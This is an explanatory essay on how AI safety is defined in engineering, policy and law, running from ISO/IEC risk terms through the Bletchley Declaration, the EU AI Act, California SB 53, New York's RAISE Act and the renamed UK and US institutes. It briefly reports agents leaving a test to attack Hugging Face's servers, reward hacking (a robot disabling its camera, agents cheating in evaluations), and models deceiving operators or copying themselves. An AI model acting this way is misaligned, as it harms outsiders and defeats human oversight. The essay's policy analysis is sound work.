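# AI safety as a field of policy: its definitions, its moral case and responsibility for AI harms

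## What safety means, and how the term came to be applied to AI

AI safety is the study and practice of keeping artificial intelligence (AI) from causing harm. Engineers, philosophers, AI companies and civil servants do not all mean the same thing by the phrase. Some are thinking of a driverless car that brakes too late, and others of a future machine that nobody can switch off. People who build railways, reactors and medical devices gave the word "safety" a fairly exact meaning decades ago, and most uses of the term in AI either adopt that meaning or broaden it.

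### Harm, hazard, risk and safety

The standard vocabulary of safety comes from *Safety aspects* (ISO/IEC, 2014), a guide for people who draft technical standards, written by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). It defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. Safety is freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and the guide treats "tolerable" and "acceptable" as synonyms. An older edition (ISO/IEC, 1990) used the wording "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm". *On the Meaning of AI Safety* (Habli, 2025) applies this wording to AI and adds only that the use of AI must cause the harm.

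In one of Habli's examples, the vision system of a self-driving car misreads a "slow down" sign in fog. The misreading is a hazard, though it has not yet hurt anyone. The probability of harm depends on how often the car meets such signs in fog, whether the misreading makes it keep its speed, and whether a driver or pedestrian can still get out of the way. The severity depends on the car's speed and who is in the road. The same software in a phone app that names road signs for tourists would make the same mistakes but injure no one. Engineers therefore call a system safe only for a stated use.

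Their procedure therefore has designers identify the likely users, then the intended use and any misuse that is easy to predict from ordinary human behaviour. Designers then list the hazards, estimate the risk from each, and reduce any risk that is too high to a tolerable level. ISO/IEC prefer removing the hazard by changing the design, then adding guards and protective devices, and lastly warning the user, because guards fail and people ignore instructions. The two bodies are also wary of the word "safe", which the public tends to understand as protected from every hazard, so they prefer the term "protective helmet" to "safety helmet".

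Safety engineers have traditionally worked with a deliberately short list of harms. *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) gives these as death, broken bones, burns, severe psychological injury, wrecked equipment and polluted land. A biased hiring decision is also a harm in the ordinary sense, because it sets back someone's interests, but for these engineers it was at most a secondary concern. In AI, the term "safety" has since widened to cover more kinds of harm, and how far it should widen is disputed.

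### Why acceptability is a further judgement

Knowing the probability and the severity of a harm does not yet tell anyone whether a system is safe. Take two imaginary systems. The first kills exactly one person every year. The second has a one-in-a-million chance each year of killing a million people, and otherwise harms nobody. Multiplying each death toll by its probability gives the expected number of deaths:

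- first system: 1 × 1 = 1 death a year
- second system: 0.000001 × 1,000,000 = 1 death a year

The two carry the same risk under the oldest definition, which treats risk as an expected value. Abraham de Moivre gave this definition in a Royal Society paper of 1711, and according to the textbook chapter *Definitions and Terminology*, finance and commerce still use it.

Few people would judge the two systems alike, though. The first kills 100 people over a century, but the deaths are predictable, so people can compensate the families and work on the fault. The second has only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster in that time, and some would prefer it because it will very probably kill no one. Others would forbid it because a million deaths at once could overwhelm a country's hospitals and government, and there may be no later chance to apply the lesson.

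The evidence for the first figure is also better than the evidence for the second. Suppose the second system's true yearly probability of disaster were one in ten thousand, a hundred times worse than its makers claim. It would still have a 99 per cent chance of running for a century without incident, so a clean record would be almost no evidence that the makers were right. An error of that size in the first system's figure would be visible in the death count within a year.

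Arithmetic cannot show which of these reactions is right, so ISO/IEC define tolerable risk as the level that people accept in a given context "based on the current values of society". They want standards writers to decide what is acceptable for probability and for severity, a distinction that multiplying the two into a single figure would hide. Tolerability also depends on cost and feasibility, so a risk that was tolerable ten years ago may stop being so once a cheap fix exists. A note in the IEC's online dictionary entry on safety in electrical energy storage, Electropedia's *safety* (2023), similarly leaves the line between tolerable and intolerable risk to be drawn case by case.

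Habli asks "acceptable to whom?" and "given what else?". He concludes that acceptability is a social matter, and that the people exposed to a risk, or representatives they trust such as regulators, should have a say in it. He also calls risk itself a social construct, because so many of the uncertainties behind an estimate are hard to measure. His point about acceptability doesn't depend on that claim, since people who agreed on the two probabilities above could still disagree about which system to allow.

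### Advanced AI systems and alignment

Much of the policy debate concerns general-purpose AI, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks across different contexts. An advanced AI system here means a general-purpose system that is among the most capable of its time. Policymakers often call such systems "frontier" AI.

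The engineering method is hard to apply to general-purpose AI because it starts from a system's stated use, and a general-purpose model has no single one. The same model may draft a contract and advise on a drug dose. Habli observes that developers often deliberately leave the purpose unspecified, while the hospital or firm that knows the purpose usually lacks the access to the model and its training data needed to estimate the risk. Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024), in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, likewise hold that some of software safety engineering applies to AI but that developers cannot rely on it alone.

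Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that leading AI systems had reached gold-medal level on International Mathematical Olympiad questions but still struggled to count the objects in a picture. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, estimated in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could complete tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours about half the time. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), METR found that about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents had joined an attack on the real servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test that July.

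Alignment, which is easily confused with safety, means making an AI system pursue the goals its designers or users intend. A system that helps a fraudster write convincing emails is aligned with its user but unsafe for other people. A film recommender with the wrong goals may do little harm beyond suggesting films people don't enjoy. Bengio and colleagues leave open whose intentions count. In their glossary, the standard may come from developers, users, a particular community or society as a whole.

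### Accident, misuse and structure

AI can cause harm by accident, through misuse, or by changing the conditions under which people make decisions. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) added the third category to a debate that had mostly recognised the first two.

An accident is a harm that arises when an AI system behaves in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misinterprets its surroundings and hits something. Misuse is when a person uses a system for an unethical purpose. For example, a criminal might have a speech generator imitate the voice of a victim's relative to extract money, and the generator would be working exactly as designed. Structural risk arises when the technology changes incentives so that competent, well-meaning people make more dangerous decisions than before. It is harder to picture because there may be no malfunction and nobody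 with bad intentions.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe use Uber's fatal self-driving crash of early 2018 to illustrate the influence of incentives. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Later investigations showed that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the emergency brake off. They feared that an over-sensitive brake would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit. The crash looks like a technical accident if one considers only its immediate cause, but competition had already made the engineers less cautious. Bengio and colleagues use the term "race to the bottom" for situations in which rivals keep cutting precautions to gain an advantage.

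Zwetsloot and Dafoe distinguish the perspectives by asking what would have happened if one person had acted differently. If a more careful engineer or a less malicious user would have removed most of the danger, the accident and misuse perspectives are adequate. If the danger would have stayed about the same, the cause is structural. By this test the Uber case is mixed, since a single stubborn engineer might have kept the brake enabled. Their clearer example is the European railway system before the First World War, whose interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilise. Historians still argue over how much the railways mattered, but the timetables could make war more likely without anyone misusing the railways.

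Negligence is hard to place in this scheme. One commenter on the online essay *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk) took the essay's point to be that much of the danger may come from conduct that is careless but not malicious, and that "accident" is the wrong word for it. The AI researcher Rohin Shah replied that the word does not excuse anyone, since people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. He thought "structural" was the more forgiving label, because it suggests that no particular person or organisation did wrong. The Uber crash supports his concern, because competitive pressure explains why the engineers disabled the brake but does not settle whether they or their managers were at fault.

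### From superintelligence to government

Worry about uncontrollable machines is nearly as old as the computer. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, warned in 1949 that a machine able to learn might act against its makers' wishes. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that could design even better machines. By 2011 the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy was using the term "AI safety engineering", and in 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* popularized the idea that such a machine might end human existence.

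Two years later, researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). They thought that talk of superintelligence could become needlessly speculative and imprecise, so they wrote about accidents in machine learning instead. They described an accident as a case where a designer had a task in mind and the system built for it produced harmful and unexpected results. The paper sorted the causes into five research problems and illustrated each with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

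Two of the problems come from giving the robot the wrong objective. It may knock over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room (a negative side effect). Or, if its reward depends on seeing no mess, it may switch off its camera (reward hacking). A third problem, scalable oversight, arises when the right objective is impractical to check often. The robot should throw out sweet wrappers and keep lost phones, for example, but it cannot ask the staff about every item. The remaining two concern learning. A robot that experiments with mopping techniques must not try a wet mop in an electrical socket (safe exploration), and habits it picked up in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor (distributional shift).

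The vase example shows why these problems needed research and not just more careful programming. A designer can subtract points for breaking vases but cannot list everything a robot might damage. Amodei and colleagues considered a general penalty for any difference between the room's present state and its initial state. A robot under that penalty would resist every change, including changes that people make. It works better to compare the room with how it would have looked had the robot done nothing, but it is unclear what "nothing" means for a robot that is holding up a heavy box.

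The paper covered only accidents and explicitly left privacy, security, fairness and economic effects to other researchers. Later surveys were broader. Gabriel and colleagues cite one from 2022, by Hendrycks and colleagues, that also covered the monitoring of AI systems and their systemic effects. The term entered government use in 2023, when the United Kingdom hosted the first AI Safety Summit and the attending governments commissioned what became the International AI Safety Report.

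### Three things "AI safety" can name

The term "AI safety" has acquired at least three meanings over this history, so the same sentence can be true under one and false under another.

Safety can be a property of a system. In the glossary of Bengio and colleagues, an AI system is safe if it is unlikely to cause harm, whether through malicious misuse or malfunction. This definition reasonably leaves out structural change, which is hard to find in any single system. For example, a model could pass every test for accidents and misuse, and its success could still lead rival companies to skip their own tests.

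AI safety is also a field of research. Fearnley and Habli say its topics include robustness, resistance to deliberate attack, ways of explaining a model's outputs, failure analysis, and safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a particular context. They find no consensus on what a safe AI system is. The field can flourish while the systems on sale remain unsafe.

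Finally, the phrase can name a policy aim, which is to reduce harm from AI across a whole society. Uber's car shows the difference between the three meanings. The car lacked the property of safety because its emergency brake was off. Better pedestrian detection is a topic for the field. A rule that stops companies from disabling brakes to impress their investors serves the policy aim. Those who set the aim decide how broad it is, and they can change its scope. The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impact. The 2026 edition, by Bengio and colleagues, covered only risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and left those broader concerns to other assessments, including one by a United Nations scientific panel.

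## How governments and laws define AI safety

*AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), an introduction to the first such summit published in the weeks before Britain hosted it, acknowledges that AI safety "does not currently have a universally agreed definition" and proposes to treat it as "the prevention and mitigation of harms from AI". Most later official texts are narrower. Several use the term without defining it, and legislators have tended to define particular risks instead.

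### A broad definition and a narrow agenda

The British definition is about as broad as it could be. It covers deliberate and accidental harms to a person, a group, an organisation, a nation or the whole world. The government listed physical, psychological and economic harms only as examples. A job applicant rejected by a biased hiring tool has usually suffered no harm in the ISO/IEC sense, but she has suffered an economic harm, so her case is a matter of AI safety under the British definition.

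The two texts also define different kinds of thing. ISO/IEC describe freedom from intolerable risk, a condition that a product can reach. The British government described an activity and set no level of risk at which the activity would be finished, so its definition doesn't help anyone decide whether a particular system is safe enough to release.

The summit's agenda covered much less than the definition. The government limited it to "frontier AI" and a few narrow systems (those built for a specific task) with dangerous capabilities. It included the narrow systems because nobody could be sure how general the riskiest future systems would be. It also limited the agenda to two types of risk, misuse (such as an AI-assisted biological or cyber attack) and loss of control over advanced systems that people would want aligned with their values.

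That left out misinformation, bias, discrimination and mass automation. The government insisted that it was not minimising these, but thought that national institutions and existing international bodies, such as the Council of Europe and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries), were better placed to deal with them. This was a reasonable division of labour for a two-day meeting of around 100 people, and it did not amount to a second definition of AI safety. But it meant that the rejected applicant's case was not on the agenda of the AI Safety Summit, even though it fit the written definition of AI safety.

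The government defined a "frontier" model by comparison with "today's most advanced models", so a model leaves the category as better ones appear. If a model could help somebody make a pathogen in 2023, it can help just as much in 2026, when it is nowhere near the frontier. Legislators have since preferred to define the category by a fixed threshold of computing power.

### The Bletchley Declaration and the first institute

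Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). New Zealand joined a year later. The declaration does not define AI safety, so readers have to infer the term's meaning from how it is used.

Early in the text, the signatories listed the matters that need attention, including human rights, transparency, fairness, accountability, safety, human oversight, ethics, bias mitigation and privacy. They would have had little reason to list bias mitigation separately if safety already meant preventing every harm from AI. They seem to have had a narrower sense of safety in mind than their host did a few weeks earlier, though the list is weak evidence because negotiators often add items to diplomatic texts to satisfy one delegation or another.

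The signatories then turned to the "particular safety risks" of frontier models, a phrase that does not rule out safety risks from other AI systems. These risks come from intentional misuse or from unintended problems in keeping a model aligned with human intent. The signatories were most worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about models that amplify disinformation. They saw a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" but did not quantify it in deaths or dollars.

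The signatories said that everyone has a role in AI safety, and that the developers of unusually powerful systems have "a particularly strong responsibility" for making them safe, through testing, evaluations and other suitable measures. None of this obliges a company to do anything. The governments "affirm", "encourage" and "resolve", and they allow for approaches that differ with national circumstances and legal frameworks. That flexibility is probably part of why the United States and China could both sign.

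Britain set up its AI Safety Institute at the same time. In the founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (UK government, 2023), ministers gave it the mission of minimising surprise "to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. They placed both safety and security in scope and planned early evaluations in four areas:

- dual-use capabilities, meaning those that could help criminals and other attackers, for example with cybercrime, chemistry, biology or large disinformation campaigns
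- societal impacts, including psychological effects, loss of privacy, manipulation, biased outputs, systemic discrimination and damage to trust in institutions
- the safety and security of the systems themselves, which evaluators would test by attacking the safeguards
- loss of control, including a system's ability to deceive its operators, copy itself or adapt when people try to intervene

The summit had left bias to other forums, but the institute's work included it. Ministers also suggested that the institute might develop techniques for finding bias in training data.

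The institute was not a regulator. It would never declare a system "safe" or bear responsibility for a company's decision to release a model. ISO/IEC distinguish estimating a risk from deciding whether people should tolerate it. In those terms, the institute would supply part of the estimate and leave the decision to others. Ministers also warned that evaluations might miss some of a model's capabilities, which would leave the estimate incomplete.

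The International AI Safety Report, which the governments at the Bletchley summit commissioned, summarises the evidence and recommends no policies. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues sort the "emerging risks" of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. They define a safe system, but they don't define what AI safety covers as a field, beyond setting the scope of their own report. That scope includes effects on jobs and on people's ability to make their own decisions, whereas the summit's organisers had left mass automation to others.

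### Systemic risk in European law

A summit statement can leave "catastrophic" undefined, but companies that face fines need to know whether a law applies to them. European legislators set a numerical threshold for computing power and described the harm in words, while California and New York set numerical thresholds for both.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has no definition of AI safety. Its first article names safety as one of several things to protect, alongside health, fundamental rights, democracy and the environment, so discrimination falls under rights. The Act has separate rules for high-risk uses such as hiring. For the most capable general-purpose models, the central term is "systemic risk", and Article 3 sets several conditions for it:

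- The risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", which are capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models.
- It must have a significant impact on the EU market.
- That impact must come either from the model's reach or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
- The risk must be able to spread at scale along the value chain, meaning through the firms and products that build on the model.

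The definition of systemic risk covers many kinds of harm, but only from highly capable general-purpose models. It sets no minimum number of deaths, and an effect on fundamental rights is enough if it is large and can spread. A simple CV-sorting program that discriminates against thousands of applicants poses no systemic risk in this sense, although the rules on high-risk uses may well cover it.

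Because capabilities are hard to measure, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. A company may argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission may designate a model below that threshold. A company whose model is covered must test it, including by simulated attack, assess and reduce its systemic risks, protect it against cyberattack, and report serious incidents. A single death counts as a serious incident, as does serious harm to someone's health, to property or to the environment, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights.

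### Thresholds in California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold. Most of its duties apply to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

The central term is "catastrophic risk". It means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage to property, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

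- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

A risk does not count if it comes from the model repeating information that anyone could already find publicly in much the same form.

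California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act could treat the same harm differently. Suppose a chatbot built on a frontier model gives wrong advice about drug doses, and 200 people die over a year, each after a separate conversation. Neither legislature seems to have had such a case in mind. SB 53 would not treat this as a catastrophic risk. Although the toll is four times the law's threshold, the deaths do not arise from a single incident, and bad medical advice is not among the kinds of model behavior the law lists. Under the EU AI Act, each death could be a serious incident, and harm to public health that spreads through many products is close to the definition of systemic risk. A lawyer for the company could still argue that much weaker models make the same mistake, so the risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities.

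The figure of 50 people marks out the risks that a large developer must plan for, not the point at which it must pay for harm. The developer must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, and follow it. It must also publish a report when it deploys a new frontier model, and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, or an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The penalty is up to $1 million for each violation. A developer may therefore comply with the law by following a weak framework, but it breaks the law if it does less than its framework promises.

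New York's RAISE Act (Responsible AI Safety and Education Act) shows how unsettled such figures are. As passed by the legislature in June 2025, it set the threshold for "critical harm" at 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. It also barred developers from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The amendments of March 2026 largely adopted California's definitions, including the figure of more than 50 people, and removed the ban on deployment. New York kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents, shorter than California's, and set penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

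The threshold changed from 100 people to 50 to match California, not because anyone had found that 50 was the right number. A threshold like this makes the law easier to administer, since a company can't plan for every conceivable injury, but it is a poor guide to how much harm a society should accept.

### Why Britain changed "Safety" to "Security"

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary in Britain's new Labour government, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in a speech at the Munich Security Conference. The announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* (UK government), said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech" and would instead concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new criminal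 misuse team would work with the Home Office on topics including how to stop abusers from using AI to make images of child abuse.

In the same announcement, Kyle said the institute's work "won't change". Ten days later, in a written statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (UK Parliament, 2025), he went further and said the new name reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on". The founding paper partly supports him, since it put dual-use capabilities first in the list of evaluations and included security from the beginning. However, ministers had also planned to evaluate biased outputs and systemic discrimination, and had placed them in the same list as loss of control. Kyle may have been right about how the institute spent its time, but its published remit had been wider than he suggested.

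Kyle (2025) gave more detail in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons committee on science and technology. He wrote that his department would handle bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports work on discrimination, and through its work on AI assurance, which concerns whether organisations adopt AI safely and responsibly. He also asked the institute to test models from any source, whether open or closed. Citing the International AI Safety Report of 2025, he kept the concern least like ordinary security, writing that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious people, and that the country must not ignore them.

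The renamed institute therefore lost bias to another part of government, gained a team on crime, and kept its work on loss of control. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation often critical of the AI industry, was more worried about the UK institute's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. In *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (AI Now Institute, 2025), it objected to the partnership, which it took as a sign that the government was turning towards using frontier AI in defence and national security. It argued that such use creates security risks of its own because frontier models have cyber vulnerabilities. Kyle had described the partnership as a way of assessing the risks of AI, which is different from using it. The objection still has some force, because an institute that works closely with a ministry may find it awkward to criticise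 that ministry's systems.

The AI Security Institute currently describes itself more broadly than its name suggests. Its stated mission is to equip governments with a scientific understanding of "the risks posed by advanced ...", and it also develops and tests ways to reduce those risks. It is now part of the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister.

### The American institute's two new names

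The Biden administration created the US AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Department of Commerce. On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Unlike Kyle, who had named the topics he was dropping, Lutnick attacked an approach, complaining in the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". He promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators.

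The six tasks the department gave the new centre nevertheless largely concern national security. CAISI was to make voluntary agreements with developers and evaluate capabilities that might threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It was also to assess foreign adversaries' AI systems, look for backdoors in them and report on the state of international competition. Finally, it was to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments and help the United States dominate international technical standards.

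Neither the word "safety" nor loss of control appears in these tasks. How much they cover depends on what "demonstrable" means. If it means that someone has already shown the harm, the centre would have to ignore a danger until it had happened at least once. If it means that testers can measure the relevant ability, deceiving an operator is as demonstrable as writing malicious code. In practice the centre has not kept to the stricter reading. Its website, under NIST's title *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, features research on how AI agents cheat in evaluations, which is close to the reward hacking that Amodei and colleagues described in 2016. The site also has an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026.

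In *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities Not Semantics*, Paulo Carvao described the renaming as a pivot from a vision of AI governance built on long-term risk mitigation and public accountability to one that put innovation, speed and competitiveness above everything else (Carvao, 2025). The tasks about foreign regulation and dominance support him, but the testing programme fits his account less well. In May 2026 the centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate models before release, as NIST reported in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. President Trump addressed both concerns in his June 2026 order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, where he rejected "overly burdensome regulation" and accepted that advanced AI brings new national security considerations.

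"Safety" also disappeared from the names of related bodies. NIST's AI Safety Consortium, a group of about 280 companies, universities and other organisations, became the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium in May 2026. According to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*, one of its six task groups will work on bias and the limitations of generative tools. The consortium therefore still covers bias, which Britain's institute gave up. The network of national institutes that Washington launched in November 2024 is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science. In *International Consensus and Open Questions on Best Practices for Automated AI Evaluations*, NIST lists ten members, including the European Union, Kenya, Japan and the United Kingdom.

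The second renaming came from an executive order of 29 September 2026, in which Trump told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), with nearly the same list of tasks. The order, printed in the Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, presents the new term as a better reflection of what frontier systems can do. But the term covers exactly the same technologies as the existing statutory definition of AI, as MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* noted. That definition includes ordinary software such as a bank's fraud detector, which is therefore "Super Intelligence" in federal correspondence. Bostrom used the word for a completely different kind of machine.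 Trump gave his science adviser 60 days to propose a new legal definition.

The centre's resources may matter more than its name. Garance Burke reported in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (Associated Press, 2026) that it receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and that in November it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told her that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. A month earlier, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* carried a report of a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials there. Some people expect closer ties to the White House to bring the centre more influence and money. But Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, told Burke that treating model safety as a matter of national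 security invites secrecy and overshadows risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights.

### Safety against security

Engineers usually distinguish safety, which concerns harm nobody intended, from security, which concerns harm that an adversary causes. The distinction affects how people estimate risk. In Habli's example, a self-driving car misreads a road sign in fog. Engineers can estimate how often this will happen from weather records and test drives. If a vandal causes the same error by putting stickers on the sign, past frequencies are a poor guide. A vandal who finds a pattern that works can put it on every sign in the city, and might adapt to the engineers' repairs.

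Some engineers distinguish safety from security differently. *The SEMA Referential Framework* (2010), by Ludovic Piètre-Cambacédès and Claude Chaudet, compares how different industries use the two words. In some usage, safety concerns accidental causes and security concerns malicious ones. In other usage, safety concerns what a system does to its surroundings, and security concerns what the surroundings do to the system. The two tests often agree, but they give different answers when a criminal persuades a chatbot to explain how to make a nerve agent. This is a security problem by the first test, because the cause is malicious, but a safety problem by the second, because the harm goes from the system to the outside world.

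Official usage in AI is closer to the second test. The International AI Safety Report counts malicious misuse as part of a system's safety, and the glossary of its 2025 edition reserves "security" for resistance to technical interference, such as a cyberattack or a leak of the model's code. The British summit's definition of safety also includes deliberate harm. California's legislators went further. Under their definition of a "critical safety incident", a developer must report the theft of a model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) if someone is injured or dies as a result, although most engineers would call the theft a breach of security.

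Both tests assume that the system and the adversary are separate, but an AI agent can be both. During a cybersecurity test, about 700 of OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. This was a hostile intrusion for Hugging Face and an accident for OpenAI, which had not meant its agents to leave the test. A defender needs the same firewalls whether an intrusion is deliberate or accidental. To prevent this from happening again, the developer must do alignment research to find out why the agents behaved as they did.

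This is why "security" was a poor guide to what the British institute would do. Taken strictly, the word would have excluded loss of control, which Kyle kept. He moved bias elsewhere, but bias is not a separate field merely because most of it is unintended, since most accidents are too. The distinction between safety and security is still useful to someone choosing between failure statistics and simulated attacks, but a ministry that relies on it to divide up the work will leave some cases with no one responsible for them.

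The table compares the main texts. "Binding" means that a public authority can penalise someone who fails to comply.

| Document | Systems covered | Harms covered | Who must act | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK government, summit introduction (2023) | All AI in the definition; frontier AI and some dangerous narrow systems on the agenda | All harms in the definition; misuse and loss of control on the agenda | Governments, companies, academics and civil society together | No |
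| Bletchley Declaration (2023) | All AI, with most attention to the frontier | A wide list of concerns; "catastrophic" harm at the frontier, without a figure | Everyone, and frontier developers above all | No |
| UK government, founding paper of the institute (2023) | Advanced AI | Misuse, societal impacts including bias, weak safeguards, loss of control | The institute, which tests but does not regulate | No |
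| International AI Safety Report (2026) | General-purpose AI | Emerging risks from malicious use, malfunctions and systemic effects | Nobody; it summarises evidence | No |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk (2024) | General-purpose models with high-impact capabilities, presumed above 10^25 operations | Large-scale effects on health, safety, public security, rights or society | Providers of the models | Yes |
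| California SB 53 (2025) | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident of a listed kind | Frontier developers, mainly those with revenue above $500 million | Yes |
| New York RAISE Act (as amended in 2026) | Frontier models, largely as in California | Largely as in California | Large frontier developers | Yes, from January 2027 |
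| Kyle, letter on the renamed UK institute (2025) | Advanced AI, open or closed, from any country | Weapons, cyberattacks, crime and risks from the models themselves; not bias | The institute | No |
| US Department of Commerce, statement on CAISI (2025) | Commercial AI systems, American and foreign | "Demonstrable" risks to national security; foreign influence | The centre, with developers who volunteer | No |

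## Three rival definitions of the field, tested on hard cases

Legislators have mostly fixed the scope of AI safety by listing harms or setting thresholds. Researchers argue over the same boundary when they ask which work belongs to the field. The answer affects what researchers read, whom they work with, which projects get money and which experts politicians consult. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, describe three answers and defend the broadest:

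- **The Safety Conception:** a research project belongs to AI safety if, and only if, it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems.
- **The Catastrophic Conception:** AI safety is only or mainly about catastrophic harms from future AI systems.
- **The Engineering Conception:** a project belongs to AI safety to the extent that it applies the distinctive methods of safety engineering to AI, such as identifying hazards and analysing risks.

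The Engineering Conception is easy to confuse with the traditional engineering definition of safety, which covers only certain harms, mainly injury and damage to property or the environment. The Engineering Conception instead restricts the methods that count as AI safety. An engineer who ran a hazard analysis on a biased hiring tool would be doing AI safety under this conception, even though a rejected application causes no physical injury.

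### Who holds each view

The British government's broad 2023 definition is very close to the Safety Conception. Harding and Kirk-Giannini find similar definitions in several other places, but most of their examples are narrower. Amodei and colleagues wrote only about unintended harm, and the former US AI Safety Institute described its concern as the risks of "advanced AI". *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) also limits AI safety to "unintended harmful outcomes", which excludes fraud that a criminal commits using a model that works properly.

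The Catastrophic Conception has clearer adherents. Harding and Kirk-Giannini quote a 2024 paper by David Dalrymple and colleagues, who describe "The AI Safety Problem" as a threat to human survival or a risk of permanent disempowerment. They also quote the AI Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion, whose founders write that misaligned AIs "may pose the greatest risk to our civilization that has ever arisen".

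It is harder to find anyone who holds the Engineering Conception in its strict form. Harding and Kirk-Giannini cautiously attribute it to Laura Weidinger and colleagues, who in 2023 called for an approach "inspired by" system safety, but that wording could mean only borrowing useful methods. The strict version is still worth testing because a standards body or an engineering funder could act on it without stating it.

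Even the Safety Conception excludes some work. A project on how AI might allow new forms of political representation aims at a benefit, so it is not AI safety. Questions about who may legitimately hold power over others often fall outside the definition too, because they are not about harm.

### What researchers profess and what they act on

Harding and Kirk-Giannini think many researchers would agree with the Safety Conception if asked, but that these researchers don't apply it in their work. They draw on the philosopher Sally Haslanger's distinction between a group's manifest concept, which its members believe they are applying, and its operative concept, which determines how they actually sort cases. For example, university managers may believe they promote lecturers for good teaching as well as research, but in practice promote only those who publish.

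Some of the evidence comes from how people describe the field. Wikipedia's article on AI safety first defines it broadly, then says it is "particularly concerned" with existential risks. Richard Ngo, who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, introduced "AGI safety" as a response to machines that might become more intelligent than people and pursue goals that conflict with ours. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of task. Harding and Kirk-Giannini take Ngo to be describing the whole field, but this is a weak example because he may have been naming only the part he works on.

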